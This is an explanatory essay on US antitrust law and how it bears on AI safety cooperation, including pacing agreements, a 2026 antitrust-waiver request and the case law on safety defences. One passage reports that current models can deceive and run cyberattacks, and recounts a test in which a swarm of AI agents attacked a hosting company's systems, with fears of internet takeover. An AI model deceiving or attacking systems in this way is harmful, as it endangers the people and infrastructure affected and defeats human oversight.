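# Antitrust law and AI safety strategies: when competition rules stand in the way, and what can be done about it

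## What does antitrust law forbid, and who can enforce it?

Antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) forbids rivals from unreasonably restraining competition, and forbids firms from gaining or keeping monopoly power by shutting others out. Several plans for lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe involve competing companies acting together, for example by sharing what they learn about dangerous behaviour in their models, adopting the same limits, or agreeing to train and release new models more slowly. Other plans rely on one careful company getting ahead of the rest or merging with a rival. Antitrust law can hinder all of these plans. This became an open dispute in September 2026, when the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, asked for an antitrust waiver and subscribers sued four AI companies.

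American antitrust law rests on three statutes: the Sherman Act of 1890, and the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. Congress wrote them in general terms and left the courts to decide case by case which practices break them, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its overview of the antitrust laws. Judges have therefore made most of the law that a company's lawyers worry about.

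### The four main provisions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws agreements between separate firms that restrain trade, or in its words "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover much ordinary commerce (two accountants who form a partnership stop competing with each other), so for over a century the courts have read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Price fixing is the typical violation. In 1975 a construction company in Louisiana sued a firm that had sold it ready-mixed concrete, alleging that the firm had conspired with other concrete makers to raise prices. The Supreme Court later settled a side issue of that suit, one that matters a good deal for penalties, in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981). Section 1 does not apply to a company that decides alone to raise its prices or hold back a product. It can be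 hard to decide what counts as an agreement, since rivals seldom sign one.

Section 2 applies to a firm that monopolises a market or attempts to, even if it has no agreement with another firm. Being a monopoly is not itself an offence, though people often misread the law that way. Marar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, a primer for policymakers, points out that a firm may lawfully come to dominate a market through a superior product, business acumen or historical accident. The firm breaks the law if it protects or extends that position by exclusion. Suppose a town's only newspaper refuses advertisements from any shop that also advertises on the new local radio station. This takes advertising away from the station without offering the shops anything better. Marar's example is Microsoft, which a federal appeals court held liable in 2001 for practices that kept competitors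 from challenging its lawful dominance of PC operating systems.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The words "may be" allow an enforcer to sue based on a prediction. If the only two supermarkets in a town want to merge, for example, the enforcer doesn't have to wait for prices to rise. Companies planning a large deal must also notify the FTC and the Justice Department beforehand and wait for a set period. Either agency can extend the wait by asking for more documents, and closing the deal without complying is illegal, according to a memo on enforcement powers from the FTC (2025).

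Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and only the FTC can bring a case under it. It covers all violations of the Sherman Act and some other practices that harm competition without fitting the older categories. The standard example is a failed attempt at collusion. If the manager of a truck-rental firm calls a competitor and proposes that both raise their rates, and the competitor hangs up, there is no agreement, so section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply. But the FTC has long treated such invitations as unfair methods of competition.

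Most safety cooperation between AI developers would raise questions under section 1, and most of the relevant case law is about how courts decide whether an agreement is unreasonable.

### Agreements that courts condemn without a hearing on the merits

Price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets belong to a small group of agreements that are illegal per se, which means the court asks only whether the parties made the agreement. The plaintiff need not prove that anyone suffered harm, and the defendants may not argue that the agreement did some good. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described these agreements as restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", and added that typically only horizontal agreements, meaning agreements between competitors, qualify. An agreement between a manufacturer and a shop is vertical,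 and courts nearly always examine it more fully.

The per se rule lets judges presume that a whole class of conduct is harmful without spending resources on the particular case. This saves courts effort but leads to some wrong decisions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes an appeals court calling this presumption both the rule's virtue and its vice. A defendant with an unusually good reason for an agreement will therefore still lose, at least if the agreement falls squarely within the class.

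To decide whether the per se rule applies to an agreement, lawyers distinguish naked from ancillary restraints. A naked restraint is an agreement between rivals simply to compete less. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably needed to make a wider, legitimate joint project work. If two plumbers keep separate businesses and agree on an hourly rate, the restraint is naked and the per se rule applies. If they merge their vans, tools and staff into a partnership that can take on jobs neither could do alone, the per se rule does not apply to the single rate they charge.

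Courts often use sport as an example. Teams in a league are competitors, but they would have nothing to sell without some agreement on how many players take the field or how long a match lasts. The Court made this point in a passage that the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces. Felstead cites a 1985 opinion in which Judge Frank Easterbrook similarly treated the fuller inquiry as the norm when cooperation adds to productivity by integrating the parties' efforts. This helps a defendant only if there is a real joint project and the restraint serves it. The plumbers' partnership, for example, would not cover an agreement with a third, independent plumber to stay out of each other's neighbourhoods.

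An ancillary restraint is not automatically lawful. It merely escapes automatic condemnation.

### The rule of reason, step by step

Most antitrust cases in the United States go through the rule of reason, under which a court examines the market and the agreement's actual effect on competition. In *American Express* the parties accepted, and the Court applied, a framework in which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

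1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff manages that, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale, that is, some benefit to competition.
3. If the defendant manages that, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

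Writers often describe the rule of reason more loosely, as weighing good effects against bad. Some appeals courts do add that as a final step, but many cases end before reaching it.

The plaintiffs in *American Express* failed at the first step. The company's contracts barred shops from steering customers towards cards with lower fees. The United States and several states showed that American Express had raised its fees to merchants by an average of 0.09% of the purchase price between 2005 and 2010, and had not spent all of the increase on rewards for cardholders. The Court held that this was not enough. A card network serves merchants and cardholders in a single transaction, so the plaintiffs had to show harm across both sides together, but the volume of card transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. The outcome of a case can therefore depend heavily on how the court defines the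 market. According to a footnote in the opinion, however, a court may find harm without defining the market precisely when competitors have agreed with each other not to compete in some way. Agreements between rival AI developers would be of that kind.

The Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) is the best recent example of a case that went through all three steps. College athletes had sued the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) over rules that capped what colleges could give them for playing. After a ten-day trial, the district court found the first step easily satisfied. The NCAA almost completely dominated the market for elite college athletes and the caps held pay down, which the NCAA did not meaningfully dispute.

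At the second step, the NCAA argued that consumers value amateur sport as a product distinct from professional sport, and that the caps preserved the distinction. The judge found the evidence thin. The NCAA's only economist on the point had interviewed people chosen by the NCAA's lawyers instead of studying any standard measure of consumer demand. Still, the judge accepted that a ban on unlimited payments unrelated to education might help sustain demand. The case then moved to the third step, where the athletes proposed lifting only the caps on education-related benefits, such as postgraduate scholarships and tutoring. Because these benefits would not be mistaken for a professional salary, this change would protect the product just as well while restricting competition less. The court struck down those caps but left the others in place, and the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed.

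The law firm Constantine Cannon, in *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, reads *Alston* as requiring a plaintiff who points to a less restrictive alternative to show that the existing restraint is "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". On that reading, a defendant need not have chosen the least restrictive rule possible, but its rule can't be obviously excessive. Anyone designing a joint project therefore has good reason to write each restriction narrowly and record why it is there.

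At the second step, a benefit counts only if it helps competition or the consumers it serves. Whether a lower risk of catastrophe qualifies is disputed.

### The quick look

The quick look is an abbreviated inquiry that falls between the per se rule and the full inquiry. A court may use it when someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that the arrangement would hurt customers, a test Felstead quotes from *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The court then presumes harm without studying the market in detail and considers the defendant's justification, which the per se rule would not allow the defendant to offer.

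Courts can also use a shortened analysis to approve agreements that are plainly harmless. The Supreme Court's official summary of *Alston* (2021) refers to determining anticompetitive effects "(or lack thereof)" at a quick look. The NCAA asked for roughly this treatment as a joint venture, but the Court refused. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site on the Court, the ruling means that shortened tests apply only in extreme cases, and an association that controls its market is not such a case.

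In *California Dental*, a dentists' association had restricted its members' advertising and argued that the rules protected patients from misleading claims about prices and quality. The Court thought this argument was plausible enough to make a quick look inappropriate. A defendant with a serious and unfamiliar justification may therefore gain a longer trial, but it can still lose.

### Why less output, lower quality or slower innovation counts as harm

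An agreement can violate antitrust law even if it never mentions prices. In *American Express*, the Court listed "reduced output, increased prices, or decreased quality" as direct proof of harm, and Felstead adds stifled innovation.

Courts ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as harshly as one to fix prices, because limiting output raises prices. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake a third fewer loaves, customers will bid up the price of the loaves that remain, even if the bakers never discussed price. There are exceptions. In 1984, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to the NCAA's cap on televised college football games, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its members, though it still struck down the cap.

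Lowering quality without lowering the price is effectively a price rise, because customers pay the same and get less. Lost innovation is harder to see because it consists of products that do not exist yet. When firms agree to delay a better product, their customers are left with the older one for longer. The firms also stop fearing that they will be overtaken by each other, which was much of their reason to do the research. This matters a great deal for AI, where developers compete at least as much on how capable their next model will be as on price. Felstead therefore discusses a joint pause in development under the heading of output restrictions, next to price fixing.

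### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of enforcer can act, each without the permission of the others.

| Enforcer | What it can bring | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Criminal and civil cases | Fines, prison terms, court orders, damages for the government's own losses |
| FTC | Civil cases under the FTC Act and the Clayton Act | Orders to stop, injunctions, civil penalties from firms that break a final order |
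| State attorneys general | Federal suits on behalf of residents, and suits under state antitrust law | Treble damages, court orders |
| Private plaintiffs | Civil suits under federal and state law | Treble damages, legal fees, court orders |

An agreement that violates section 1 (*Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*) is a felony. The maximum fine is $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for any other person, and an individual can go to prison for up to ten years. Monopolisation carries the same penalties (*Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty*). If the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss exceeds $100 million, a court can fine a corporation up to twice that gain or loss. Prosecutors generally keep criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing and bid rigging, so an executive who joined an openly announced safety project would be an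 unusual target, though the statute does not rule out prosecution.

Civil suits are the more likely threat, and private parties bring most of them. Anyone injured in their "business or property" by an antitrust violation may sue and recover three times the proven loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. This includes consumers, because the Supreme Court held in 1979, in a case about hearing aids, that a person who pays too much because of price fixing has lost property. A class action can combine millions of customers' claims, even if each lost very little. Later private suits are easier if the government has already won its own case, because the final judgment serves as initial proof of the violation.

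In the Louisiana concrete case, Texas Industries, the only firm the builder had sued, wanted its alleged co-conspirators to pay their share of any judgment against it, a right that lawyers call contribution. The Supreme Court refused because the statutes created no such right and Congress had meant treble damages to punish and deter, "not to ameliorate the liability of wrongdoers". Each participant is liable for the whole loss, so a plaintiff can collect all of it from any one of them.

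Suppose three firms overcharge their customers by $10 million in total. The customers' claim is trebled to $30 million. If they sue only one firm and win, that firm owes the full $30 million, whatever its share of the sales, and cannot make the others contribute. If they sue all three and two settle early for $2 million each, courts subtract the settlements after trebling the damages, so the last firm faces $26 million. Even a defendant with a decent case will therefore feel pressure to settle before the others do. The opponents of contribution in *Texas Industries* compared joining a conspiracy to Russian roulette, and saw that risk as a reason to keep the rule. The Court also acknowledged the concern that such heavy penalties may deter firms from legitimate agreements, and left the matter to Congress.

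For a company considering a joint safety project, the number of independent enforcers may matter as much as the size of the penalties. The natural first step is to ask the Justice Department, which can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable answer is valuable, especially against the risk of prosecution, but it doesn't bind other enforcers. In the American Express litigation, the Justice Department chose not to pursue the case further after losing in the appeals court, and even opposed the petition that Ohio and other states filed with the Supreme Court, but the Court heard the states' case anyway (Brunell 2018). The states lost, but the department could not stop them from pursuing the case, and it cannot stop a private plaintiff either. Conduct is safe from all four enforcers only if an exemption covers it, and that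 exemption must come from a statute or from a doctrine that courts have drawn from one.

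## Why would a safety-focused actor want antitrust law kept out of the way?

Some companies, funders, institutes and officials work on AI mainly to lower the risk of catastrophe. These safety-focused actors may see competition as part of the danger. A frontier developer (a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability) may want six more months to test a new model but expect to lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. If the rival expects the same, both skip the tests, even though each would prefer that both run them. An agreement would let both run the tests, but section 1 of the Sherman Act restricts agreements between rivals.

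### The race as a two-player game

Suppose developers A and B must each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. The made-up numbers below show how much each developer values each outcome, counting both profit and its own concern about safety. A's number comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

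If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same holds for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

A promise to slow down doesn't change the outcome, because A still gains by breaking it whether or not B keeps its own. A binding agreement changes the outcome by penalizing racing. With a 2-point penalty, racing brings A only 2 when B slows and −1 when B races, so A does better by slowing, which brings 3 and 0. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough. But someone has to be able to detect a breach, and the agreement has to be legal, since courts generally do not enforce illegal contracts. Antitrust law can therefore make the agreement unenforceable even if nobody sues over it.

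### A price cartel has the same payoffs

Now suppose A and B are the only two cement makers in a region. If both keep their prices high, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 4, while the other earns nothing. If both cut prices, each earns 1. The numbers are the same as before, so each firm does better by cutting its price, and both would be better off with a binding agreement to keep prices high. But here the public benefits if the firms can't make that agreement, because cement stays cheap.

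The two cases differ in how they affect people outside the agreement. Builders who buy cement from a cartel pay more, and some of them build less. A pacing agreement, in which frontier developers limit how fast they train or release more capable models, also hurts customers, who wait longer for a better product. But it may protect everyone, including people who have never used the product, from a model that its developer did not understand well enough to control. Outsiders gain overall if that protection is worth more than the delay, but if the danger is small or the developers waste the extra time, the agreement harms them as a cartel would.

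A court cannot tell from the payoffs which kind of agreement it is judging. It would need evidence about AI risk, but antitrust doctrine starts with the agreement's form and its effect on competition. Knowing that the developers are sincere would not be enough either. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, an essay in his business newsletter, accepts that the developers may mean what they say about pacing, but adds that the extra time would also be strategically useful to them. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio, in *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), remarks that if three fierce competitors in any other industry agreed on the same day to regulate how fast their products improve, people would call it a cartel.

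### The case for cooperation before 2026

The race argument predates the current dispute. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked why companies would underinvest in safety when unsafe products are usually bad for business. In most industries, customers, liability law and regulation push companies towards care. Askell and colleagues thought these pressures were probably weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how risky a complex model is, so they can't refuse to buy the riskier one or insist on a discount. Much of the harm may also fall on people who aren't customers. The paper's example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers.

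Competition makes the problem worse if being first brings an advantage, because careful development takes time. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on this condition. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulation, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. To examine a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this.

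The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table above. Companies cooperate more readily if mutual restraint brings large gains (the 3), if a race hurts everyone badly (the 1), if a company loses little when its rival cheats (the 0), and if the cheater gains little (the 4). The fifth condition is trust, which doesn't help with these payoffs because A does best by racing even if it is certain that B will slow down.

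Trust starts to matter once A gains less by cheating than by cooperating when B cooperates. Suppose the 4 falls to 2.5, perhaps because customers punish a company that cuts corners. A should then slow down if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the 0 also rises to 0.5, so that A loses less when B cheats, that threshold falls to one-half. Measures much weaker than a binding limit can therefore help, at least if the temptation to cheat is modest to begin with. Askell and colleagues propose four such measures: correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

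The game also changes if the developers play it repeatedly. Suppose each will slow down for as long as the other does, but will race forever after a single betrayal. A company that cheats then earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With these numbers, cheating leaves the company worse off if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. Cartels can hold together in the same way without a written contract. The arrangement breaks down if the race has an endpoint, because nobody can punish a betrayal after someone has won. Askell and colleagues consider the case for such an endpoint speculative, and think AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead.

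*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation, mainly under European Union competition law. Some were modest, such as sharing information and setting standards. Others would require large sacrifices. Under a "windfall clause", for example, a company would commit in advance to giving away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Hua and Belfield wanted both to uphold competition law and to make cooperation succeed, and they concluded that companies that structure these arrangements carefully should not face serious competition concerns.

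But Hua and Belfield also thought that legal uncertainty could discourage companies from cooperating, even if no investigation followed. They pointed out that private claims can far exceed the official penalty. When the European Commission ruled against the payments company Mastercard, it imposed no fine, yet by 2021 Mastercard faced a £14 billion claim in Britain on behalf of 46 million consumers. A safety-focused actor who accepts the race argument can therefore object both that antitrust law may forbid a pacing agreement that would benefit the public and that it may scare companies away from lawful safety work.

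### What Anthropic's chief executive asked for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had for years favoured a different way out of the race, in which companies would compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives an example from hiring. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If recruits and customers reward care, a developer that slows down alone gets more than 0, and competition achieves part of what an agreement would.

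By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought this was enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, gives two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which Anthropic had described in an essay that June. The other is a test in July during which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

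He would slow down now because current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, and he thinks that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him, so researchers would have had little to study. In the game, the payoff from slowing together therefore depends on how the developers use the time.

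The title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026 to which the essay links. Amodei does not propose to halt training. His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
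- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how anyone would verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators immediately, without asking its rivals. Il Foglio observes that such a commitment binds only the company that makes it, whereas the other two parts would also bind competitors. The evaluators matter to the later parts too, because penalties work only if breaches are detected, and evaluators could detect them.

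Antitrust law bears mostly on coordination among the developers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists what such coordination might restrict: the computing power used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and Holland & Knight quote a footnote in which he mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He also argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which is the attraction of the 3, 3 outcome. But a plaintiff's lawyer would want to show something close to this, that each company could slow down without fear of being overtaken.

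Accounts differ on how much protection the industry wants. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Law360) reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown itself. A waiver that covered only discussion would leave developers exposed to antitrust liability as soon as they agreed on limits, so a safety-focused actor who wants a pacing agreement would need the broader exemption.

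Even a broad waiver would only permit an agreement. It could not make any developer join, and one that stayed out could race ahead while the others slowed. Amodei acknowledges this in his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, where he calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. He supports voluntary cooperation in the meantime because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

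The follow-up essay of November 2026 moves further towards legislation. Amodei now summarises the middle part of his plan as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He outlines a possible law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. If a statute set the limits, each developer could slow down by obeying it, without any agreement with its rivals, so an antitrust waiver would matter much less. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with such a law should not protect a developer from liability for harm it causes through carelessness.

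### How legal risk can deter lawful cooperation

A company may avoid a lawful project if it fears that a court will wrongly find the project illegal, or that it will have to pay to settle a weak claim. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year in total. It joins a safety project with its rivals. Subscribers sue, claiming that the project delayed improvements and cost them 5% of a year's value. That is $120 million, which trebling raises to $360 million. If the developer's lawyers believe the project is lawful but still see a 5% chance of losing, the expected cost is $18 million. Legal fees are extra, and the developer must pay its own lawyers even if it wins.

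Suppose the project would prevent $200 million of expected harm to the world, 5% of which would have fallen on the developer. The developer's own benefit is $10 million, which is less than $18 million, so a company considering only its own finances would decline. The project would still be well worth doing, because other people would receive the remaining $190 million of benefit. Any damages paid to subscribers wouldn't change this, since they would only move money from the company to its customers.

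Joint liability increases a developer's potential loss further. If three developers of that size took part, a plaintiff could try to collect the whole $1.08 billion from any one of them. A company that assumed it would be the one pursued would put its expected loss at $54 million, given the same 5% chance.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, however. If the chance of losing is 0.5%, the first figure falls from $18 million to $1.8 million. The argument also assumes that subscribers can show a loss. That is plausible if the developers agree to delay releasing models, but much less so if they only warn each other about a dangerous behaviour one of them has found, since a warning need not delay any product. And $18 million is not much to a company of this kind. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five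 years, or $200 million a year on average. If legal risk deters such companies, it is more likely because of a small chance of an enormous judgment, or executives' worry about their own liability, than because of the average cost.

### Is the deterrence real?

The evidence that antitrust law holds back safety work comes largely from the companies that want the law relaxed and from legal scholars reasoning about incentives. Felstead writes that the risk of antitrust scrutiny "may deter" collaboration even when the benefits are demonstrable, which is a claim about what could happen. The blog AI Central, in *The "Safety" Cartel*, quotes Anthropic as saying that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Amodei made a similar point in his remark about legally challenging coordination.

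The companies' lobbying is somewhat stronger evidence than their statements, because it costs money and loses them political goodwill. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, from PYMNTS, reports that the request has already met resistance in Washington. But a company that mainly wanted relief from competition would lobby for the same exemption.

Still, AI companies have cooperated a good deal despite the legal uncertainty. According to AI Central, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share safety-testing protocols and take part in joint evaluations. They have continued since December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the official guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including the safety zones that told companies which arrangements the agencies would normally leave alone. If uncertainty were a strong deterrent, this work would probably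 have shrunk after the withdrawal, but AI Central describes it as increasingly formal. We can't know whether it would have grown faster with the guidelines in place.

OpenAI's leaders have also played down the obstacle. Two days after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, Stan reports. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, which adds that they were discussing an industry standards body. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise thinks developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a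 waiver suggests.

Lehane had an interest in calling the work lawful because his company was already doing it, and subscribers sued over the alleged slowdown within days. The companies' actions later in the autumn are also hard to interpret. At the end of September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and thezvi writes in *AI #188* that it gave them the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. In November OpenAI published data on how its models' early training had improved over time, urged other developers to do the same, and proposed using the figures as a pacing measure, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. A company that felt paralysed by antitrust law would hardly have done this, but by then OpenAI had some political cover.

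All of this evidence is testimony and anecdote, and none of it measures how much safety work antitrust law prevents. Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because Lehane meant joint work on safety, while Amodei's legal worry was about coordination that would limit how fast the companies advance. Antitrust law could be a weak deterrent to shared testing and a strong one to a pacing agreement. That would also fit the invented figures above, where the cost depends on customers having lost something. Measuring the effect would require knowing which joint projects company lawyers had stopped, and companies rarely publish their legal advice.

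## Can safety justify an agreement that reduces competition?

Several groups of competitors have argued in American courts that competition in their field was dangerous, and the courts have almost always refused to treat that as a defence. Courts are more receptive to an agreement that gives customers a better product than they could otherwise buy.

### The engineers who said price competition was unsafe

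The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from bidding against each other on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that bidding would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public.

The trial judge made no findings on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that he didn't need to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition is itself harmful. The Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Engineers often work on large projects that affect public safety, but the Court held that this did not justify an exception.

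The ban was also broad, covering simple projects as well as complicated ones, and experienced clients as well as those whom a low bid might fool. The Court left the society free to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. That kind of rule helps clients compare offers, whereas the ban stopped them from comparing prices at all.

Individual engineers could still refuse to bid. *The United States Supreme Court Decision* (Quinn, 1980), a legal column for a professional journal, explained that the ruling stopped the society from prohibiting competitive bidding but did not require it. By the same logic, an AI developer that thinks a model is unsafe can hold it back on its own, but it can't defend an agreement with its rivals by saying that competition makes everyone careless.

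### Dentists, defence lawyers and college athletes

The Court applied the same reasoning to health care in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, and they asked dentists for X-rays to check claims. The federation forbade its members to send them. It had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson. The federation argued that X-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

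The Court used the rule of reason and found the case easy because the dentists had agreed to withhold something their customers wanted, with no benefit to competition. The Court rejected the defence in law because the dentists, like the engineers, were claiming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. It also rejected the defence on the facts. One of the federation's founders had told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money", and the dentists had no evidence that the insurers' decisions had harmed a patient. Only licensed dentists working for the insurers could recommend refusing a claim.

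A future defendant might argue that the Court did not need to reject the defence as a matter of law. In its reply brief, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the government had told the Court that the case did not raise the question of how to treat claims about quality of care, because the dentists had offered no factual support for theirs. So a defendant with strong evidence could try to distinguish its case from the dentists'. The engineers' case would be harder to distinguish, because the courts there treated such evidence as irrelevant.

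The federation also claimed that the insurers' use of X-rays broke Indiana law. The Court replied that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it is illegal. AI developers who believe that a rival's release breaks the law would likewise have to complain to the authorities.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at public expense had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They said they were acting for the sake of justice and argued that better pay would mean better representation. The Supreme Court condemned the boycott under the per se rule, without weighing that benefit against the harm to competition.

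The NCAA did a little better in *Alston*, where it kept some of its limits on athletes' pay because of its argument about what consumers want. But it also asked the Supreme Court for special treatment, arguing that its rules served the social purpose of higher education. The Court refused and said such requests belong with Congress.

### The universities that agreed on financial aid

The main case on the other side is *U.S. v. Brown University* (1993), from the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. In 1958 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the eight Ivy League universities formed a group called Overlap. They agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, which ruled out merit scholarships. When several of them admitted the same student, they jointly decided how much the family should pay. In its *Competitive Impact Statement*, the U.S. Department of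 Justice described this as a conspiracy to restrain price competition. The universities' formula differed from the one Congress had set for federal aid, and each difference made the aid less generous.

MIT defended the agreement as a way to help poor students. MIT admitted students without regard to their ability to pay and met the full financial need of those it admitted, although it could have filled every place with students who paid full price. If the universities had used scholarships to compete for the most talented students, some of that money would have gone to families who didn't need it. MIT's *Post-Trial Brief* (1992) argued both that Overlap "enhanced quality" and that a court should consider non-economic justifications.

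The trial judge found the agreement unlawful after a shortened analysis. The appeals court reversed that decision because he had not adequately considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications", and sent the case back. A safety-focused actor would want to cite the words "social welfare". But the appeals court did not find the agreement lawful, and MIT settled with the government before another trial, so no court finished weighing the benefits against the harm. The decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit's region, and the Supreme Court has since rejected the NCAA's argument based on social purposes in *Alston*.

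Weis, one of the three appeals judges in *United States v. Brown University*, would have gone further. He argued in dissent that student aid is charity and therefore outside the Sherman Act. He borrowed an antitrust treatise's example of two philanthropists who agree that one will care for the homeless on the east side of town and the other for those on the west. That argument would not help companies that sell AI subscriptions, because they would be restricting commerce. Weis also pointed out that Congress had passed an interim law in 1992 that let universities agree on general principles for aid but not discuss individual students.

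### Safety as part of what customers buy

A defendant has a better chance if it argues that safety is part of its product's quality. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an "essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, meaning something they compete on. If customers value safety, an agreement that makes models safer gives them a better product.

The best support for this argument is *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Board of Regents* (1984), the case about televised college football. The Supreme Court struck down the cap on broadcasts, but it pointed out that a college that alone required its players to attend class might soon be unable to compete on the field. If all colleges adopt such rules together, fans get a kind of football that might otherwise not exist. A frontier developer makes much the same argument when it says it would fall behind if it alone were careful.

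The argument works well when customers can't judge safety for themselves. Suppose a safe heater costs $80 to make and a risky one costs $50. Customers would pay $100 for a heater they knew was safe and $60 for one they knew was risky. If half the heaters on sale are safe and customers can't tell which, they will pay up to $80 for any heater, and the makers of safe heaters earn nothing. If the share of safe heaters falls any lower, their makers lose money and leave the market. A shared test and label would bring safe heaters back, because customers could recognise them and would pay up to $100.

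An agreement to stop selling risky heaters altogether would be much harder to defend. Customers can already read what they need to know on the label, and some may still prefer to save $40. If the makers ban the cheaper heater anyway, they are deciding that customers can't be trusted to choose, which is close to what the engineers argued.

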